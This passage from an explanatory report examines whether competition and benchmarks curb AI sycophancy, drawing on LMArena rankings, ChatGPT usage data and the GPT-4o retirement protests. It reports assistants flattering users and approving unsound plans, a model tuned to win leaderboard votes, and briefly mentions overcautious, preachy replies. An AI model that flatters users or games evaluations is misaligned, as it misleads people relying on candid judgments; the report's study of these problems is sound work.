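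Updates can also make a score obsolete without notice. In the original Spiral-Bench results from August 2025, GPT-5 showed roughly ten times as much bad behaviour as good on the openings that Kirgis and colleagues later reused. When they tested GPT-5 in October through the same API and under the same name, the ratio had reversed. A buyer relying on the August results wouldn't have known about this improvement, and a later update could also make the assistant worse.

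Current tests also leave out much of what long-term users experience. Klem and Peters opened a new conversation for every prompt, and Kirgis and colleagues used ChatGPT's temporary chats, so that earlier conversations couldn't influence the replies. This makes the comparison fair but excludes the effect of memory. A twenty-turn conversation is also very short compared with Brooks's three weeks.

### Rankings based on users' votes

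On LMArena, the best-known public ranking of AI models, a visitor enters a prompt, receives replies from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry formula, which developers also use to train reward models. Hiding the models' names prevents people from voting for a favourite brand, but doesn't stop them from voting for the reply that flatters them. If a more flattering model won 60 of every 100 votes against an otherwise equal one, it would score about 70 points higher, which could move it up many places.

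Meta's release of Llama 4 in April 2025 showed how a company can take advantage of this. Meta advertised a score of 1417 for its Maverick model, which put it second on LMArena. But the score came from an experimental version that Meta had optimised for conversation and that developers couldn't download. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, in which the experimental version often gave long, cheerful replies full of emojis. The version that Meta released ranked around 32nd when LMArena added it to the site.

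LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customised to appeal to voters, and it tightened its rules. It has since adjusted its default scores for the length and formatting of replies. This removes some of the reward for showy presentation, but a short, plain reply can still tell users they are right. The episode is stronger evidence that companies can tune a model for votes than that voters reward sycophancy in particular, because the experimental version differed in several ways.

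A high rank isn't a sign of sycophancy either. Among the 12 models in *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* that had LMArena scores, those with higher scores were less likely to reverse their opinions. Users also vote for correct and useful answers, and these models differed greatly in ability. Flattery may matter more when voters compare two models of similar ability, as buyers choosing between leading products often do.

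### Researchers, companies and ordinary users

Researchers get the most from these tests because they can change one instruction, keep everything else the same, including the questions and the judge, and see whether the assistant becomes more candid. The judge's faults matter less here because they affect both results. Researchers can also check one another's work. Klem and Peters released 57,000 replies and the program that collected them from the apps, and Pulipaka and colleagues released all 500 of their scenarios.

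A company that tests an assistant before buying it, as the bank could, can also try to reduce its sycophancy by changing its instructions. When Pulipaka and colleagues instructed the models to put accuracy first, Gemini 3.8 Flash's failure rate on sycophancy fell from 64.4 to 7.4 per cent, a larger drop than the gap between the best and the worst model without the instruction. But Gemini also became colder, failing to respond properly to the user's feelings in 41.8 per cent of the conversations that tested this, up from 5.5 per cent. A different instruction that also asked for warmth reduced sycophancy to 24.9 per cent without this side effect. The researchers wrote that instruction to do well on their own test, so a buyer would need to check it on other material, such as the bank's old loan applications. For a company that can run such tests, the published rankings are mainly useful for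 drawing up a shortlist.

Nobody seems to have measured how many ordinary users consult sycophancy benchmarks, and the results appear mostly in research papers. The teacher would have to find the right paper, understand that "framing" and "indirectness" are faults, and work out whether the model in her app is the one in the table. Few people are likely to do all this, so the benchmarks alone probably do little to increase the share of buyers who are informed. If she did look, she would learn more about how an assistant will treat her business plan from tests in which a user seeks approval for an idea than from tests that use math questions.

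GPT-6 Astra was among the best models in the September test, but it still gave way in more than a quarter of the conversations. If it approved the buyer's plan, she couldn't tell from the score whether it had given way again.

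## How have customers and companies responded?

ChatGPT's user numbers are an obvious place to look for signs that flattery drives customers away. When it withdrew the flattering update of April 2025, OpenAI said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. By October the number had passed 800 million, according to Tech.eu's *ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly active users, says Altman* (2025). In February 2026 it was about 900 million, and eWeek's *ChatGPT Nears 1 Billion Weekly Users in Record Growth Surge* (2026) reported more than 50 million paying consumers.

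This growth doesn't prove that customers were indifferent to flattery. The update was in use for only a few days, and the market was expanding quickly. Between late April and early October, ChatGPT's weekly users grew by an average of about 13 million a week. If 1 per cent of its users (5 million people) had left over the update, growth at that rate would have replaced them in about three days. The totals also include anyone who opens ChatGPT once a week, so a user who no longer trusts it with a business plan but still asks it for recipes counts the same as before.

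### Time, visits and switching

Grant's *ChatGPT hits a soft patch* used phone data from a panel run by the analytics firm Apptopia and found that the number of daily ChatGPT users stopped growing in early September 2025. People aged 17 to 25 spent more time in the app than any other age group in July, but the least by October.

*ChatGPT's mobile app is seeing slowing download growth and daily use* (2025) reports Apptopia's estimates for the United States. By mid-October, the average daily user spent 22.5 per cent less time in the app than in July and opened it 20.7 per cent less often. The article suggests that OpenAI's less sycophantic models may have contributed, which would mean that customers used the app less because it was more candid. But by these figures the average visit was only about 2 per cent shorter, so people mostly came less often and talked for about as long when they did.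 Apptopia itself attributes the decline to the novelty wearing off. Fewer people were abandoning the app altogether, which also doesn't look like a reaction against a colder assistant.

Competitors gained market share over the same months. In February, Fortune (2026) cited Apptopia figures that put Gemini's share of the chatbot app market at 25.2 per cent, up from 14.7 per cent, and Grok's at 15.2 per cent, up from 1.6 per cent a year earlier. These gains are hard to attribute to candour, because Apptopia (2026) points to Google's distribution through Android and Search, and sycophancy tests give conflicting results on whether Gemini flatters more or less than its rivals.

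Most people also had nothing to compare ChatGPT with. The venture capital firm a16z estimated that, for most of 2025, fewer than 10 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users visited another large provider. Only 9 per cent of consumers paid for more than one of four leading AI products.

A dispute unrelated to sycophancy shows what a customer revolt looks like in such data. At the end of February 2026, OpenAI announced a deal with the US Department of War, after Anthropic had refused one. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) reports that US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app almost quadrupled in a day and that one-star reviews rose by 775 per cent. Protesters spread the slogan "Cancel ChatGPT", and Claude reached the top of Apple's App Store, according to Fortune (2026). Yet a few days later, ChatGPT's US daily users were only 2 per cent below the previous week's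 level.

The protesters knew which company had signed the contract and which had refused, so they knew which one to switch to without having to judge the quality of any answer. Nobody seems to have published comparable figures on uninstalls or cancellations for the weekend of the flattering update.

### GPT-5 and the campaign to keep GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe as less validating and more likely to challenge delusional thinking. Psychiatrists at Stanford and the non-profit Common Sense Media found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, although it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation.

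Many users were furious. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes in which a user said that GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression and had a "warmth and understanding" that felt human. One possible interpretation is that OpenAI reduced the flattery and customers demanded it back.

But OpenAI had changed several other things on the same day. Willison (2025) notes that the older models disappeared from consumer accounts without a notice period. VentureBeat reported that a fault in the "autoswitcher", which chooses the version of GPT-5 that answers, misrouted prompts. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI tweaks GPT-5 to make it ‘warmer and less annoying’* (2025) lists complaints that replies were shorter and slower and that even paying users could send fewer prompts. Even users who disliked flattery could have been angry about these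 problems.

Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou (2026), in *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement*, measured the reaction using 668,063 Reddit posts about AI assistants. After GPT-5's release, the share of positive posts about OpenAI's models fell by 3.5 percentage points and the share of negative ones rose by 10.3. Complaints about removed features and forced upgrades increased, but so did complaints about worse performance and inconsistent behaviour, including broken writing and coding routines.

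Protesters on X used the hashtag #keep4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined 1,482 English posts from the first nine days. About 27 per cent expressed attachment to the model and 13 per cent described depending on it for work or other tasks; some did both. One user had named the assistant Rui and wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Others objected mainly to having no say. Posts that mentioned a loss of choice were nearly twice as likely as others to use the language of rights.

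*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) followed the hashtag for eight months and collected 61,846 posts. Of these, 22,879 gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, and a language model sorted them by up to two reasons each. The last column of the table gives a judgment on whether OpenAI could have met each complaint without making its assistant flatter users.

| Reason for keeping GPT-4o | Share of posts giving a reason | Could OpenAI meet it without flattery? |
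|---|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support and a continuing relationship | 36.7% | Partly, since support doesn't require agreement |
| Style and quality of replies | 30.6% | Partly, depending on what the user liked |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29.2% | Yes, with notice and a choice of models |
| No equivalent alternative | 28.2% | Depends on what the user found missing |
| Wider public or ethical concerns | 25.2% | Mostly |
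| Personal support and shared working history | 11.4% | Mostly, if the new model could carry them over |

These categories can't show how many people wanted flattery, because warmth and unearned agreement can fall under the same heading. A user who writes that GPT-4o "understood" her may mean that it noticed she was upset or that it always took her side, and she might not see a difference. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a clinical assessment of successive GPT models, disputes in its title the common complaint that the newer models had lost their empathy.

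The campaigners were also a small and unusually committed group. The posts Wu studied came from 6,270 accounts, which published about ten each, and those Lai studied came from only 381. Only 2.3 per cent of the posts that Wu could classify were mainly about alternatives to GPT-4o. Lai suggests that people who saw their companion as inseparable from OpenAI's model couldn't take it to a competitor, so they could only try to persuade the company to reverse its decision.

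Users who protested the removal of GPT-4o succeeded at first. Within a day of GPT-5's launch, Altman promised to restore GPT-4o for Plus subscribers, and by 12 August all paying users had it back. *ChatGPT-4o is coming back after massive GPT-5 backlash* (Digitpatrox, 2025) reports his admission that OpenAI had "underestimated" how much people cared about some of the things they liked in GPT-4o. Ticong's headline, *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* (2025), mentions cancellations, but no reliable count of them has appeared.

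### What people chose when they had both

For the next six months, paying customers could choose between GPT-4o and its successors. Their choices are a better test of demand than the August protests, because people could act on their preference instead of just posting about it. OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT in two weeks because only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day.

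That percentage understates demand because most of the people in the denominator were free users, who couldn't choose GPT-4o. Fortune (2026) estimated that 0.1 per cent was about 100,000 people, based on 100 million daily users. If OpenAI meant 0.1 per cent of its 900 million weekly users, the number would be 900,000. These estimates equal 0.2 to 1.8 per cent of the 50 million subscribers, which is more than OpenAI's figure but still a small minority.

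Users also didn't fully control which model they got. In September 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that the system could switch from the user's selected model to another during a sensitive or emotional conversation. People who wanted GPT-4o for such conversations may have stopped choosing it because they often didn't get it. Others may have stopped because the newer models had become warmer.

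The number of #keep4o posts peaked around GPT-4o's retirement on 13 February, according to Wu, but this time OpenAI didn't reverse its decision. Altman had said in August that the company would watch usage to decide how long to keep the model. It seems to have done so, since the second protest drew more posts on X than the first, but few people were still using GPT-4o.

### What companies changed, and why

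In response to the April episode, OpenAI sped up its work on tests for sycophancy and promised to change its training and let more users try models before release. The best-documented causes of this response are public ridicule and the staff who had already noticed the problem. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found that OpenAI employees had begun work on such tests before the update. They also report that Anthropic developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022, before any viral scandal about ChatGPT could have prompted it.

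OpenAI made GPT-5 less validating for reasons other than lost customers. According to the Times, the company grew more concerned because of the April embarrassment, disturbing emails from users and a study with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in which people who used ChatGPT the most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Adam Raine's parents sued later in August, after GPT-5 came out. Their lawsuit may have had more influence on OpenAI's decision to switch sensitive conversations to other models, which it announced on 2 September. The timing fits, but it doesn't show what motivated the company.

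OpenAI also published an estimate that 0.15 per cent of users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and it named less "emotional reliance" as one of GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o. Such figures are useful, but they measure a possible consequence of flattery rather than how often the assistant flatters. The teacher with the cargo bike plan could be misled by a single reply without becoming emotionally attached to the assistant.

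Customers had a much clearer influence on the assistant's tone. Altman promised that GPT-5 would become warmer but not as "annoying" as GPT-4o, according to heise's *GPT-5 too unfriendly*. OpenAI later said that feedback from paying users had "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let people choose a friendly style or adjust the assistant's warmth and enthusiasm. Rahimzadeh and colleagues found that sentiment partly recovered with GPT-5.1, mostly because people complained less about what they had lost in August, not because they were enthusiastic about GPT-5.1.

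Competition pushed in the same direction. In October 2025, Turley declared a "Code Orange" and told employees that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, he wrote that the safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5 per cent by the end of the year.

A warmer tone need not mean more flattery, and it could make candour easier to sell. But users may not notice if a friendlier assistant has also become more willing to approve of their plans. In January 2026, OpenAI promised to reduce "overly cautious or preachy responses". That would improve an assistant if it stopped lecturing people about harmless requests, but not if it stopped mentioning January to the teacher.

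Other companies responded to criticism mainly by describing what they were already doing. When the large study of sycophantic advice appeared in *Science* in March 2026, no company commented directly, but Anthropic and OpenAI pointed to their recent work on reducing sycophancy, according to the Associated Press report in ScienceAlert. This shows that both companies wanted a reputation for candour by then, but not that the criticism changed either product.

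Some companies also advertise honesty or something close to it. xAI promoted Grok 3 as "maximally truth-seeking". Rahimzadeh and colleagues found that positive and negative posts both became more common after its release, and that some critics thought it fell short of the claim. In early 2026, Anthropic's Super Bowl advertisements mocked OpenAI's decision to put advertising in ChatGPT. Claude rose from 42nd place on Apple's App Store into the top ten and stayed there. People can see whether an assistant carries advertisements, so Anthropic could compete on that without asking anyone to trust its claims about Claude's answers.

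A promise of candour is much harder to check. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* contrasts OpenAI's public commitment to "rigorous measurement" with its lack of a sycophancy test in April 2025.

### Can corporate buyers protect everyone else?

A bank that tests assistants on old loan applications might protect the teacher without knowing it. Suppose flattery would earn a company an extra €30 million a year from consumers but lose it €50 million a year in contracts with businesses that test. If everyone gets the same assistant, the company loses €20 million a year by flattering, which gives it a reason to be candid with consumers too. But if a separate business version costs only €5 million a year, the company can keep its contracts, flatter consumers and gain €25 million a year. Testing by businesses therefore protects consumers only if maintaining two versions costs the company more than it earns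 from flattering consumers.

Developers who build software on OpenAI's models can already use a dated version that stays the same when ChatGPT changes. Wu notes that the newest fixed version of GPT-4o dates from November 2024. A bank using it would not have received the flattering update of April 2025, so it would have had no reason to complain. OpenAI also offered developers the changing ChatGPT version, but withdrew it in February 2026.

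Organisations that use ChatGPT itself get less protection from sudden changes, but still more than ordinary consumers. OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* says that these customers can turn on some older models for a limited period. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* says that Enterprise customers kept the original GPT-5 models until 19 February 2026, six days after most consumers lost them. Paying for a business account doesn't always help, though, as one of the August protesters had a team account without access to GPT-4o.

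A business can also solve the problem for itself by changing the assistant's instructions, which worked well for Gemini 3.8 Flash in the test by Pulipaka and colleagues. A bank that finds an instruction that works has little reason to press Google to retrain the model. The instruction helps only the bank's own staff and customers, while retraining might have helped the teacher too.

It is also unclear how many companies choose an assistant for its candour. The Information reported that more companies were cancelling chatbot subscriptions, perhaps because Google and Microsoft include similar tools in office software that the companies already buy. Companies that test assistants carefully may care most about tasks such as programming, where they can measure success. Claude 4's release brought the largest improvement in sentiment in Rahimzadeh and colleagues' study, and most of the praise was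 about coding. Programmers who reward an assistant for working code put some pressure on it to be accurate, but not necessarily to give an honest opinion of something like a shop.

Some corporate buyers may even prefer flattery. A bank loses money if an assistant approves of unsound businesses, but a company that offers an assistant to its own customers may care more about whether they enjoy using it and come back. Such a company could test products thoroughly and still choose the more agreeable one.

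### Two readings of the record

The strongest evidence that competition works is that companies changed course without losing large numbers of customers. OpenAI withdrew a flattering update within days, and its next major model was less validating. If the threat of losing customers is enough to make a company correct a fault, it will do so before many people leave, and its sales will show little effect. Smaller rivals also have a strong incentive to offer something better. Lee estimates that ChatGPT's mobile audience was 60 times as large as Claude's in early 2026, so Claude could have grown by 60 per cent by attracting 1 per cent of ChatGPT's users.

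Buyers who want a less sycophantic assistant have some choice, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Astra each did comparatively well in some of the 2026 tests. Apptopia found that the share of users abandoning Claude fell from 55 per cent in August 2025 to 36 per cent in February 2026, but the known reasons for Claude's popularity in this period are coding, advertising and the Pentagon dispute. Neither model's developer has shown that its sycophancy results won it customers.

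Most of the evidence that competition does not curb sycophancy comes from inside OpenAI. Users in its A/B test preferred the flattering update and came back more often. When the company then released a less validating model, customers protested and its head of product worried about growth. In both cases, ordinary market signals favoured the more agreeable assistant, and the opposition came mostly from staff, researchers and critics. More than a year later, ChatGPT's app was the most sycophantic of the four that Klem and Peters tested, although their measures partly penalise warmth.

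This doesn't prove that competition makes assistants flatter more. GPT-5's results on Spiral-Bench improved between August and October 2025, while OpenAI was under pressure to make it friendlier. OpenAI could investigate the question more directly than any outsider. It could A/B test two versions of ChatGPT that are equally warm but differ in candor, and publish how many people in each group cancelled.
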